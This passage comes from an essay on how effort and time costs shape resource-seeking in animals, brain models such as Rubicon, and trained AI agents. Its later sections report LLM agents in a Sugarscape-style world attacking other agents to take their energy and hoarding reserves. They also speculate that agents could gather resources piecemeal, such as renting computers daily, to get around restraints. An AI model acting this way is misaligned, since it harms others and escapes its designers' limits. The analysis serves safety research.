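| Four pellets against none | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The damaged rat prefers the small reward only in the first row. These rats support the restraint claim, since giving effort more weight leaves them with less food. But the maze contains nothing that would make later climbs easier. A rat that could drag a box up to the barrier might have shown the opposite effect.

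Treating effort as a single quantity to weigh against reward may also be too simple. Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014) found in *Not all effort is equal* that rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) turned towards the large reward as often as healthy rats in the first few trials, but were much less likely to climb the barrier once they reached it. They concluded that the ACC helps an animal persist with a course of action against resistance, rather than choose the course. Habit could also explain why the damaged rats still turned towards the large reward, because they had practised doing so for weeks before surgery.

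When rats had to press a weighted lever instead, Holec and colleagues found no significant effect of ACC damage, even when the lever was weighted with 40% of the rat's body weight. Rats also don't need the ACC to wait for a larger reward. Damage to other regions does affect waiting, so brains seem to weigh effort and delay at least partly separately, as an objective with both λ and a step penalty does.

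### What dopamine contributes

Dopamine might determine how much weight the brain gives to the effort an action takes, or how much it gives to the expected benefit. If an animal has to climb to reach food pellets, low dopamine would make the climb seem more off-putting in the first case and the pellets seem less attractive in the second.

The maze is a poor way to tell whether a rat has become more averse to effort or less interested in food. Suppose a rat values an arm at β × food − λ × effort. Tripling λ and dividing β by three have the same effect on which arm is better in every row of the table, because that depends only on the ratio of β to λ. The two changes would differ in how reliably the rat chose the better arm. With no barrier, dividing β by three would shrink the advantage of the larger reward from 2 to 0.67, and a rat that sometimes made mistakes should make more of them. Loss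 of dopamine hardly changed choices without a barrier, which is some evidence against a general loss of interest in food.

A similar result comes from another version of the test, in which a rat can either press a lever several times for food it likes or eat ordinary chow lying in the cage. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* reports that drugs blocking dopamine consistently shift animals towards the option that takes less effort. If the drugs had simply removed the animals' appetite, the animals would have had little reason to turn to the chow.

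Yee's *Neural and Computational Mechanisms of Motivation and Decision-making* describes evidence that dopamine in the human striatum, the larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens, increases sensitivity to the benefits of mental effort relative to its costs. The rats' choices also reveal how benefits are weighed against costs. The evidence that dopamine changes this weighting is much stronger than the evidence on whether it does so by changing sensitivity to benefits or to costs.

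The ACC and dopamine also seem to do different jobs. Walton, Croxson and colleagues, in *The mesocortical dopamine projection to anterior cingulate cortex*, removed dopamine from the ACC and found no effect on the rats' choices. *Training Willpower* proposes a chain in which the amygdala signals the expected size of the reward, the ACC combines this with the costs of each action, and the nucleus accumbens acts on the result. On this view, losing the ACC and losing dopamine in the accumbens disrupt different steps, but either loss makes the rat turn to the easy arm.

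### Two accounts of the ACC

In 2013 Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed that the ACC calculates the expected value of control, the benefit a person can expect from concentrating on a task minus the cost of concentrating. In their model, the ACC determines how much control to apply based on signals about rewards, effort, difficulty and conflict between possible responses.

Suppose a correct answer earns $10. Moderate concentration gives a 70% chance of success at an effort cost equivalent to $1, and intense concentration gives a 90% chance at a cost equivalent to $4. Moderate concentration is the better choice because its expected value is $6, compared with $5 for intense concentration. If the prize doubles to $20, the values become $13 and $14, and intense concentration becomes the better choice.

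Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017), in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, objected that nobody had yet turned this theory into a detailed model with falsifiable predictions. The theory specifies what the ACC should calculate but not how it learns to do so. They suggested that a model by Tom Verguts, Vassena and colleagues could fill this gap.

Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti (2015), in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, start with the best possible choice of effort. If r is the reward, d the difficulty, c the cost of each unit of effort and E the amount of effort, the value of trying is

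r × E/(d + E) − cE

(Here c is an effort price and does the job of λ.) The fraction is the chance of success. It rises with effort, but more slowly as effort increases. The best amount of effort is

E = √(dr/c) − d

or zero if this is negative. With a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.2, the best effort is 0.8 when the difficulty is 0.2, 1.25 when it is 1.25, and zero when it reaches 5. Easy tasks don't need much effort and very hard ones don't repay it, so effort peaks in between.

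Under this formula, a useful tool can either increase or decrease the effort an agent spends. An agent facing a task of difficulty 5 does nothing. With a tool that cuts the difficulty to 1.25, the agent works on the task, with a 50% chance of success and a net value of 0.25. With a better tool that cuts the difficulty to 0.2, it works less than with the first tool, but its chance of success rises to 80% and its net value to 0.64.

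A brain can't look up r, d and c, so Verguts and colleagues also built a model that learns from experience. Its inputs are the present task and, after each attempt, the reward and the effort cost. For each task, the ACC keeps two estimates, one of the value of making an extra effort, or "boosting", and one of the value of not boosting. After each attempt, it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

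new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − cost − old estimate)

With a learning rate α of 0.5, a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.2, an estimate that starts at 0 rises to 0.9 after one success, 1.35 after two, and eventually 1.8. The output is a signal that makes the correct response stand out more from the others. In one simulated task, the model has to answer 7 × 6 and tends to confuse 42 with 48. According to the published equations, boosting raises its chance of answering correctly from about 46% to 88%. With a reward of 2, boosting is worthwhile if its cost is below about 0.85.

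To imitate the loss of dopamine, they trained the model normally and then made it judge each arm of the maze as if it could not boost. Like dopamine-depleted rats, it still chose the larger reward when there was no barrier and avoided it when there was one. The effort cost in the model hadn't changed, but without boosting the model was less likely to get over the barrier, so the large reward was worth less to it. This explanation differs from both a higher effort cost and a lower benefit, but it fits less easily with how well depleted rats climb when the other arm is empty.

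*Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018) gave the ACC more control over its own learning. One part of the model chooses actions, and another learns how much dopamine and norepinephrine, a related chemical, the brainstem should release. Dopamine changes the size of the reward signal, norepinephrine changes how much effort the model makes, and releasing either incurs a penalty. The model can therefore keep working when food is several steps away, by strengthening the reward signal from intermediate steps. It performed a wide range of tasks with the same settings, including tasks that involved learning in changing conditions and tasks that required physical or mental effort.

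The finding that rats don't need dopamine in the ACC itself is hard to reconcile with this model, in which dopamine acts there during the task. It is easier to reconcile with the earlier model, in which dopamine in the ACC is needed mainly for learning, because the rats had learned the maze before the operation. Neither model fully explains the ACC. Vassena and colleagues note that it is active in most tasks researchers have tried, and that some models explain much of this activity as a response to unexpected events, without any calculation of effort.

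### Where the cost of effort comes from

All of these models assume that effort is costly. Physical effort, such as climbing, is costly partly because it uses energy. It is harder to explain why mental effort is costly.

*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, a 2026 review by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, compares three main explanations on one task, the N-back. A person watches a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. People rate the task as more effortful as N rises, and will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions.

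- Different tasks use the same brain resources and would interfere with each other if a person did them at once. Concentrating on one task therefore means giving up the others, and effort is the feeling of what the person gives up.
- Effort reflects how far a person's beliefs have to move. Picking one response from two equally likely ones takes 1 bit of information, while picking one from eight takes 3 bits.
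- Some patterns of brain activity are hard to reach or hold, because of how the brain's regions are connected. Demanding tasks need those patterns, and holding them takes more energy.

Otto and colleagues don't choose between the explanations. The first doesn't easily explain why the N-back takes more effort when N is 3 than when N is 2, because whatever else a person could be thinking about is worth the same in both cases. It works only if the harder version leaves less room for daydreaming. The second and third overlap, since changing a belief also takes energy.

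The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 80% of that maintains its resting state, so only about 4% of the body's energy varies with what the brain is doing. Yet brains may conserve energy even when food is plentiful. In flies and mice, artificially increasing the energy supply to memory circuits improved long-term memory, which suggests that something had been limiting it.

The effort an animal feels can differ a good deal from the energy it uses. People's ratings of effort depend on the context and on which other options they have seen, and someone absorbed in a demanding task may barely notice any effort.

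These explanations have different implications for resource-seeking. If effort is costly because tasks compete for the same machinery, extra machinery, such as a notebook or an assistant, would reduce the cost. If the cost comes from changing beliefs, practice would help more, because a practised person already expects the right answer. This extends the argument of Otto and colleagues, who don't discuss acquiring resources.

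### What a second is worth

Animals also have to decide how fast to act. *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic* (Niv, 2007) reviews a model in which a rat weighs the extra effort of acting quickly against delaying every later reward by acting slowly. The opportunity cost of time is what the rat could have earned in that time, which is its average reward per second after subtracting effort.

In a simple version, acting with delay τ takes C/τ of effort, and each second of delay costs the average reward rate R. The total cost of an action is

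C/τ + τR

A slightly longer delay reduces the first term by C/τ² per second and increases the second by R per second. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

τ = √(C/R)

With C = 4 and R = 1, the best delay is 2 seconds. If R rises to 4, the best delay falls to 1 second.

R, the rat's net gain per second, depends on its own behaviour, but the values are consistent with each other. If each lever press earns food worth 4 and the rat presses every 2 seconds, it uses 2 in effort per press and keeps 2, a net gain of 1 per second. If the food is worth 8 and the rat presses every second, it uses 4 in effort per press and keeps 4, a net gain of 4 per second. Doubling the food's value therefore doubles the rat's pressing rate and quadruples its net gain per second.

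The opportunity cost of time therefore differs from a step penalty, which stays the same however well the agent is doing. Suppose a rat could make a 10-second detour for 20 units of reward. A rat earning 1 unit per second would forgo 10, so it should make the detour. A rat earning 4 per second would forgo 40, so it should keep pressing the lever. With a fixed penalty of 1 per second, both rats would make the detour. As an animal's reward rate rises, more small acquisitions stop being worth its time.

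The same cost is much less of a limit on an acquisition that speeds up everything the animal does. Suppose the rat could make the lever lighter, so that C falls from 4 to 1. With food worth 4, its best delay falls from 2 seconds to half a second, and its net reward rises from 1 per second to 4. With food worth 8, its net reward rises from 4 per second to 16. The rat with the better food loses four times as much for each second it spends lightening the lever, but gains four times as much for each second it uses the lever afterwards. If the work takes time but no effort, either rat should do it if it will then use the lever for more than a third as long as the work took. R cancels out of this decision, just as λ cancelled out of the decision about the cart.

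With the lighter lever, each press still takes 2 units of effort because the rat presses faster. It presses four times as often, so it spends four times as much effort per second as before. When an agent's time is worth what it can earn, a resource that makes work easier can lead to much more work.

Appetite limits this because R measures what the food is worth to the animal, and food is worth less to a rat that has eaten. If the worth of each reward falls from 4 to 2, the best delay doubles from 2 seconds to 4. Niv describes a simulated rat that presses the food lever more often when it becomes hungry. It also grooms itself and pulls a chain for water more quickly, because hunger has raised the worth of time in general. An artificial agent that counts money or points has no equivalent of satiety unless a designer provides one.

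Niv suggests that the brain represents R by the steady background level of dopamine, not its brief bursts. This would explain why animals act faster with more dopamine and more slowly with less. Dopamine-depleted rats in the maze experiments were also slower to start at first. But Niv's proposal doesn't explain why these rats stop climbing. An action costs 2√(CR) in total at the best delay. If C is 4 and R falls from 4 to 1, the cost of climbing falls from 8 to 4, so a rat with low dopamine should still climb, but more slowly. Dopamine probably affects how the brain weighs effort against benefit as well as how it values time.

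### Do effort-averse creatures acquire less?

Animals that dislike effort still build up stores. Squirrels and jays spend much of the autumn hiding nuts and seeds to eat later. Suppose a squirrel takes 1 minute to bury a nut, 1 minute to dig it up and 10 minutes to find a fresh one in winter. If it loses half its buried nuts to theft or forgetting, each nut it recovers takes 3 minutes in total, 2 for burying and 1 for digging. Burying would save time as long as the squirrel recovered more than one nut in nine.

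A squirrel in its first autumn has never seen a winter, so it is unlikely to have worked out that it will need stored food. Natural selection has favoured squirrels that bury nuts, regardless of how the effort feels to them. The hoard has a natural limit because a squirrel can eat only so much before spring, and burying more nuts would take effort without saving any effort later.

Anthropologists have modelled how human foragers decide how much effort to put into a tool. In these models, making a better net or spear takes time away from catching food, and each further improvement adds less than the one before.

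Suppose a forager spends m hours making a net and then fishes with it for s hours. The catch per hour is F × m/(m + 1), so a net that took 1 hour catches half as much as a perfect one, and a net that took 9 hours catches 90% as much. The average catch over the whole time, including the time spent making the net, is

F × m/(m + 1) × s/(m + s)

This is greatest when m = √s. A forager who will use the net for 4 hours should spend 2 hours making it, and one who will use it for 100 hours should spend 10. Longer use justifies more tool-making, for the same reason that more deliveries justified the cart. But 25 times as much use justifies only five times as much work on the net, because each extra hour of work improves the net less.

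F has no effect on the best value of m. A forager on a river with twice as many fish catches twice as much but should make the same net, because an hour away from the river also means missing twice as many fish. If making the net instead used up something whose value didn't rise with the catch, such as a fixed amount of cord, the forager on the richer river would have more reason to make a good one.

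So an aversion to effort makes creatures avoid acquiring things they will use too little to justify the effort, but it doesn't generally make them acquire less. It can even be why they make a tool or a store. Much of the restraint in these examples comes from other limits, including how much an animal can eat, how long a tool will last and how far somebody has to carry it.

### When effort becomes rewarding

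Effort can also be rewarding in itself. Mice will run in a wheel that takes them nowhere, so the running is the reward rather than a means to something else. *Preference for Exercise vs. More Sedentary Reinforcers* describes an experiment in which mice chose between a running wheel, sweet pellets and an odour. A drug that depletes dopamine made them choose the wheel less and the pellets more. The experimenters also made the wheel harder to turn, to see whether this would reduce its appeal in the same way.

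People sometimes value a result more because it was hard to achieve, and Yee notes that effort can add to value as well as subtract from it. The psychological theory of learned industriousness suggests how people might learn this. If hard work regularly leads to a reward, the feeling of working hard gradually becomes rewarding itself, much as a sound that always comes before food does. A child whose teachers praise persistence might then persist at a task that nobody will praise.

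Learned industriousness would lower λ, and in extreme cases make it negative. A negative λ would reverse the warehouse robot's decision about the cart. If the deliveries were going ahead regardless, the robot would prefer whichever plan took more effort, so it would build the cart only if it would use it so little that building it took more effort than it saved. Someone who spends forty hours making a chair that a shop sells for $50 may also prefer more effort, and so may not want faster tools.

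A negative λ removes the incentive to acquire things that save effort, but it also removes the restraint on acquiring things that take effort to get. An agent that had learned to enjoy hard work might even prefer a resource because it was difficult to obtain. A designer who relied on effort to limit acquisition would therefore need to keep λ from changing with experience, which animals' brains don't do.

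## A brain model with built-in effort and time costs

The psychologist Randall O'Reilly and his colleagues have built Rubicon, a computer model of how an animal chooses a goal, commits to it and sometimes gives it up. Time and effort count against a goal before the model commits to it, and in favour of giving up afterwards. Rubicon contains an earlier model, PVLV, which covers only how dopamine responds to rewards and to the cues that come before them.

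### From PVLV to Rubicon

Dopamine cells typically fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected and pause when it is worse. The simplest models explain both with one running prediction of reward. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) instead uses two systems, "primary value" and "learned value", which give the PVLV model its name. The learned value system, which represents the amygdala, learns which cues come before a reward and sets off a burst when one appears. The primary value system, which represents the ventral striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, learns when to expect the reward. It cancels the burst when an expected reward arrives and makes the cells pause when the reward fails to arrive. Experiments on animals give some reason to separate the two systems. In a simple one-system model, the burst moves from the reward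 to the cue as the animal learns. But when the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue, animals develop a burst at the cue and keep almost all of the burst at the reward.

Rubicon adds to PVLV a simulation of how a brain keeps a goal in mind while working towards it. The *Rubicon* chapter of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* credits the original theory to the psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer in 1987. The name compares committing to a goal with Caesar's crossing of the river Rubicon. During goal selection, the brain compares possible goals and is selective about which one it adopts. During goal engagement, it has committed to one goal and mainly values finishing it. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with solitaire. People can find it a chore to decide which game to play, and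 then play for hours without asking whether the game is worth the time.

Experiments with people support the distinction. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly, describes a study in which people chose between two goals and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Adults and children who learned the costs after choosing tended to stick with their choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it. In another study, people increasingly ignored information about alternatives as they progressed toward a goal, but still responded when that goal lost value. So a cost probably restrains people most if they know about it before they commit.

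### One goal from start to finish

O'Reilly's group tests Rubicon in a simulated maze, which pkg.go.dev's *choose* (2025) describes. A simulated rodent faces several arms. Each has a cue at the entrance and may have food, water or some other outcome at the end. Some arms are longer than others, and some can include a hill that takes more effort to climb. One trip goes as follows:

1. The rodent has drives, such as hunger and thirst. If it is hungry, it turns left or right until it sees a cue that it associates with food.
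2. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicts the outcome, and another frontal region estimates how much that outcome is worth.
3. The ACC predicts the costs of getting there, including effort and uncertainty. The software also counts time, separately from effort.
4. A further frontal region, the prelimbic cortex, combines the benefit and the costs into an overall utility.
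5. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, have learned which plans are good bets. If this one is good enough, they let it through, and the frontal regions hold the outcome, the plan and the expected costs in memory. The rodent has now committed itself.
6. The counters for time and effort restart at zero and rise as the rodent goes down the arm. The model becomes less responsive to other cues and compares its progress with what it expected.
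7. If the rodent reaches food that is better than expected, dopamine rises. If it gives up, dopamine dips. Either way, the model updates its estimates for the next choice.

Indecision also has a cost in the model. While the rodent has no goal, the effort it wastes raises a measure of urgency, which makes the rodent more ready to commit to one.

Costs don't reduce the final reward by simple subtraction, as they do in J = V − λE − cT. According to pkg.go.dev's *axon*, the documentation for the underlying software, the model discounts the benefit multiplicatively if it outweighs the costs. Suppose it multiplies the benefit by 1 minus the cost, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A cost of 0.25 then takes 0.2 off a benefit of 0.8, but only 0.1 off a benefit of 0.4. Saving effort is therefore worth more to an animal with a better meal ahead of it. With a fixed effort price λ, saving one unit of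 effort is worth the same whatever the meal. (The maze documentation lists improper discounting of the reward among its unfinished work, so the simulations may not have followed this rule exactly.)

### The give-up rule

At each step of the pursuit, the model gives up with a probability of

P(give up) = 1/(1 + Wcontinue/Wgiveup)

Each W is the sum of three terms:

- Utility. The costs so far add to the weight for giving up, and the benefit the model still expects adds to the weight for continuing.
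- Timing. As the pursuit goes on, the model adds up its predictions that the reward is due. Call this total S, and call the amount by which the prediction still varies V. The weight for giving up depends on S(1 − V), and the weight for continuing on (1 − S)V. The model therefore tends to give up once it has a settled expectation that the reward should already have come.
- Progress. The model estimates its distance from the goal. Getting closer favours continuing, and moving away favours giving up.

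With the utility term alone, the rule simplifies to

P(give up) = cost/(cost + benefit)

Suppose food is worth 10 to the rodent and each step down the arm adds 1 to the cost. After five steps, the chance of giving up is 5/15, or one third. After ten steps, it is 10/20, or one half.

Now suppose the rodent has a resource, such as a smoother path, that halves the rate at which costs build up. The cost doesn't reach 10 until step 20, so the resource doubles the time before the chance of giving up reaches one half. The software compresses large costs so that they grow more slowly, but the time still doubles because the same raw cost always gives the same compressed cost, and the rodent takes twice as long to reach it.

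The average pursuit less than doubles in length, though, because the rodent can give up at any step before then. If the reward never comes and the model applies the rule after every step, the average pursuit lasts 4.3 steps without the resource and 6.0 with it. The resource has a larger effect on distant goals. If the food is ten steps away, the rodent reaches it 3% of the time without the resource and 14% with it.

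A resource that saves only effort has a smaller effect. If time accounts for half of each step's cost, halving the effort reduces the total cost per step from 1 to 0.75, so the chance of giving up reaches one half after about 13 steps instead of 10.

The other two terms can matter more than the cost. In the table's example, all the terms have equal weight. Early in the pursuit, S is 0.2 and V is 0.8. Later, S is 0.9 and V is 0.1, and the rodent has started to move away from the food.

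| Term | Early, for giving up | Early, for continuing | Late, for giving up | Late, for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Timing | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Progress | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.24 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.81 |

The chance of giving up is 11% at the early step and 68% at the late one. Lowering the late cost from 0.60 to 0.30 would reduce the late chance only to 64%, because the food would still be overdue and the rodent would still be moving away from it. If the cost stayed at 0.60 but the rodent were approaching the food as it did early on, the chance would fall to 52%. In this example, a resource that produces visible progress increases persistence more than one that saves effort.

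### Comparison with costs in reinforcement learning

| | Step penalty | Action cost | Rubicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cost fixed or learned? | The designer fixes it | The designer fixes it for each action | The designer fixes the weights on time and effort, and the model learns how much of each to expect |
| When does it enter the decision? | At every step, whatever the agent does | When the agent takes a costly action | As a prediction before commitment, then as a running total during pursuit |
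| Does it reset between goals? | No, it continues until the episode ends | No, each action costs the same whatever the goal | Yes, the counters restart at each commitment |
| Do benefits fade as a drive is satisfied? | Only if the designer adds this | Only if the designer adds this | Yes |
| What ends pursuit? | The end of the episode | Nothing built in, but the agent may stop acting | Reaching the outcome or giving up |

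A reinforcement learning agent also learns to expect costs, because its estimates of future return include them, so its learning differs less from Rubicon's than it seems to. But it usually learns from a single number that combines everything good and bad, as *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* points out. Rubicon estimates benefits and costs separately, so it can respond differently to a goal that has become less valuable and one that has become more difficult.

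Rubicon's time cost resets when it finishes or gives up on its current goal, which it can always do. The cost therefore affects what Rubicon pursues even in a life with no fixed end, where a constant penalty per step would make no difference.

Drives limit acquisition in a way that neither kind of penalty does. The model multiplies the value of each outcome by the strength of the drive it satisfies. Food worth 10 to a hungry rodent is worth only 2 when its hunger falls to a fifth of that level. At a cost of 5, the utility term alone then raises the chance of giving up from 33% to 71%. Hunger can return, so the rodent will look for food again later, but it has little reason to collect ten meals at once. As in Niv's model, this limit comes from appetite rather than effort.

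### What the maze simulations found

GitHub's *Rubicon Choose Results* (2024) reports tests in a maze with six arms. The arms formed two groups with the same three outcomes, so the model could reach each outcome by two arms. The researchers ran the comparison 25 times. When one arm was less likely to pay off, the model clearly avoided it, even if the difference in probability was fairly small. It also learned to avoid arms that took more effort, but only large differences in effort had a noticeable effect.

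These results show that the simulated rodent can learn effort costs and act on them. They also suggest that unreliable rewards discourage it more than hard work does, at least with the settings the group used. An empty arm has a particularly strong effect because the model learns directly from the missing reward. The size of this effect depends on an adjustable setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of how real animals weigh effort against risk.

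The simulated rodent doesn't learn all of its behaviour in the maze, either. A built-in instinct steers it towards suitable cues at first, and the simulated cortex gradually takes over. Like the real rats, it also has no way to make later trips easier. A better test of resource-seeking would let it fetch a ramp that flattened the hill, and vary how many trips it would make afterwards. Until somebody runs such a test, we can only infer from the model's design what it would acquire.

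### Why the model might acquire less

Rubicon commits to one goal at a time, so an agent that chooses badly may miss better opportunities while it pursues that goal. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience therefore predicts that goal selection will be conservative, favouring short, easy goals over long, hard ones. It says active goals usually last seconds to minutes, while O'Reilly and colleagues had allowed hours or perhaps a few days. Most projects to acquire money, computers or influence take longer than that. They are also less predictable, and uncertainty counts against a goal in the ACC's estimate.

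The theory describes selection as a search for the best ratio of benefit to cost, which strengthens the preference for small goals. Suppose one goal has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a benefit of 100 and a cost of 60. The first has the better ratio, 2 compared with about 1.7, but an agent that subtracted costs from benefits would choose the second, for a surplus of 40 instead of 1. It isn't clear how closely the simulated rodent follows the ratio, because the expected utility that pkg.go.dev gives for each arm subtracts the cost instead of dividing by it.

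A ratio also makes the size of the penalty matter less. If the designer doubles the weight on all costs, every ratio falls by half and their order stays the same. The agent might then reject more goals as not good enough, but it wouldn't switch from one goal to another.

The warehouse robot shows how a preference for short goals can prevent an agent from acquiring resources. Each delivery brings an immediate benefit, while building the cart takes a lot of effort and brings none. A robot that counted only immediate benefits would never build the cart, even with 100 deliveries ahead of it. This preference restrains the robot much more than an ordinary effort penalty does, but it does so by making the robot short-sighted. It would also stop the robot from acquiring tools that its designer wanted it to have.

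### Why the model might acquire more

The robot will ignore the cart only while having a cart has no value of its own. PVLV gives the model a way to learn such a value. Mollick and colleagues show that it can account for second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to value a cue because it predicts another cue that predicts a reward. If a robot with the same kind of learning sometimes found a cart and made its deliveries more easily, the cart could become a cue for good outcomes, and getting one might then become a goal in itself. The simulations haven't tested this with tools, but this kind of learning would let an agent learn to seek a resource without working out in advance how many deliveries the resource would serve.

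An agent can also pursue a long project as a series of short goals. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes larger plans as a background that influences which step the agent chooses next. The effort and time counters restart each time the agent commits to a goal, so dividing up a project makes the agent much less likely to abandon it.

Suppose acquiring a resource takes 20 steps, each step costs 1, and the resource is worth 10. If the agent treats this as a single goal and uses only the utility term, its chance of finishing without giving up is about 4 in a million. If it instead treats the project as ten goals of two steps each, and each goal seems worth 10, its chance of finishing all ten is 39%. Even if each seems worth only 1, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, more than 200 times the chance with a single goal. The agent may also keep what it has already gained when it gives up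 on a small goal, so it can try again later.

This considerably weakens the restraint for any resource that can be acquired a little at a time. A bias towards short goals might stop an agent from planning to buy a data centre, but not from renting one more computer each day. The bias would better restrain projects that bring no recognizable result until the end.

Effort costs may also lead the agent to look for resources once it has committed to a goal. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that people who meet an obstacle are much more likely to change their plan than to abandon their goal. Holton and colleagues give the example of someone who has decided to make lasagne, finds that the usual shop has no pasta sheets, and might drive to another shop rather than cook something else. An agent with the same tendency would respond to rising costs by looking for another way to finish, which could include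 getting a tool or help. An agent that compared all its options afresh at each step would be more likely to drop the goal.

Commitment could also keep an agent acquiring a resource that is no longer useful. Holton and colleagues point out that people can go on pursuing a goal after it stops serving the values that led them to choose it. They cite the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who observed that people may start a game of football for exercise or company but play to win once it is under way. Similarly, an agent that set out to save $10,000 for a machine might keep saving until it had $10,000, even if the price fell to $5,000. The give-up rule would stop it only if the expected benefit fell, the costs rose or progress slowed. Saving money often brings steady, visible progress, which O'Reilly and colleagues think makes a goal hardest to leave.

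An agent of this kind may not stop when it has finished its work. O'Reilly and colleagues propose that being without a goal is unpleasant, and the software makes the simulated rodent readier to commit to a goal the longer it goes without one. With an ordinary effort cost, an agent with nothing useful left to do would do nothing, because anything else would take effort. If a designer copied Rubicon's urgency into an artificial agent, the agent would instead lower its standards until some goal met them, and collecting more resources might be one of the few goals still available.

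## What trained agents do under effort and time costs

Rubicon estimates time and effort whenever it chooses a goal, but most trained agents have no such step built in. Their designers subtract a penalty from the reward during training, and the finished agent usually runs without a reward signal. A cost that counted in training may therefore play no part in the agent's later decisions. A represented cost is one that the agent takes into account when it chooses.

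### Efficient habits and an aversion to effort

If a designer trains the warehouse robot with a penalty on effort, and it never comes across a cart during training, it might learn efficient habits, such as taking short routes and lifting smoothly, without learning to judge new options by the effort they would save. It might instead learn an aversion to effort and compare every option by how much work it takes. Or it might learn neither, because the penalty was too small or because it found a way to lower the measured effort without lowering the actual effort, as Graves's networks did with their updates.

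Now somebody leaves the materials for a cart in the warehouse. As before, the cart takes 200 units of effort to build and saves 9 units per delivery.

| What training produced | With 10 deliveries left | With 100 deliveries left |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient habits | Carries the loads by the usual short route | Carries the loads by the usual short route |
| An aversion to effort | Carries the loads, because the cart would save only 90 units | Builds the cart, because it would save 900 units |
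| Neither | Has no reason to prefer either option | Has no reason to prefer either option |

Watching the robot once isn't enough to tell which of these it learned. If building a cart always saved effort in training, the robot might build one out of habit, and with 100 deliveries left this would look just like an aversion to effort. The difference would appear only if it also built a cart for ten deliveries, when building one takes more effort than it saves.

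The camera that raises the value of each delivery can also be used to test whether a robot is averse to effort or has only learned to walk short routes. Over 100 deliveries, the camera is worth installing only at an effort price below 1, so a robot with an aversion equivalent to a price of 1.5 would not install it, but a robot that had only learned to walk short routes might.

Language models complicate this because they can become economical without any penalty. The Alibaba team that built ROME, a language-model agent for programming, found that long-winded reasoning made agents less efficient. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team therefore left such reasoning and redundant tool use out of the examples the model learned to imitate. A language model can also plan around a cost described in its instructions, such as two units of energy per move, even if nobody has ever penalized it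 for moving.

### A world where moving uses energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. The instructions gave the agents no goal, not even survival. Agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving one square uses 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message uses 1, and producing an offspring uses 150. Stepping onto a food source gives an agent 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies.

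Moving uses little energy compared with what food provides. Food two squares away both horizontally and vertically takes four moves to reach, which use 8 units of energy, and returns 50. An agent that seeks energy at all should nearly always fetch food it can see, so the energy used in moving is unlikely to limit resource-seeking in this set-up.

In a test with one agent at a time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accumulated nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This may have been a sensible precaution, since the published instructions don't specify when the run would end. In another test, with GPT-4o mini, most agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units, while a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves. All of them ran on the same model and needed the same number of units for each action, so those requirements can't explain the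 difference.

Effort and time costs also can't explain a difference between two models in a world with two rich patches of food. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit of 60, much like animals that had eaten enough or the mild optimizers described earlier. Agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring, though moving used twice as much energy as staying put. They behaved as if the extra energy didn't matter, which was probably true given how much they had.

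In the harshest test, two agents were side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

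Every one of these percentages is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

One attacker wrote that staying still would only use up more of its energy, and concluded that attacking might be the best option. Losing energy at every step may therefore have pushed the agent to acquire more quickly, much as a high step penalty led the robot in the grid to take another robot's tyres. The instructions also specified an energy loss for moving, waiting, messaging and reproducing but none for attacking, so attacking used less energy than any other way of getting it. However, what a model writes is weak evidence of why it acted, and there was no comparison group of agents that could wait without losing energy.

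Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models survival instincts. A narrower reading fits the results better, because one added sentence seemed to change so much and five of the eight models didn't attack at all. Either way, the experiments don't separate the restraint claim from the incentive claim, because moving always took the same amount of energy and agents had no way to reduce the energy later moves would take.

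### A vending machine with a daily fee

Backlund and Petersson (2025) varied a running cost in *Vending-Bench*, where a language-model agent manages a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and tells a helper program when to refill the machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, and its score is its net worth at the end. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

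The fee resembles a step penalty, except that it comes out of the money the agent needs to buy stock. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini, a small model, with fees of $0, $2 and $5, using five runs at each level. They compared the number of items sold rather than net worth, because the fee itself would change net worth.

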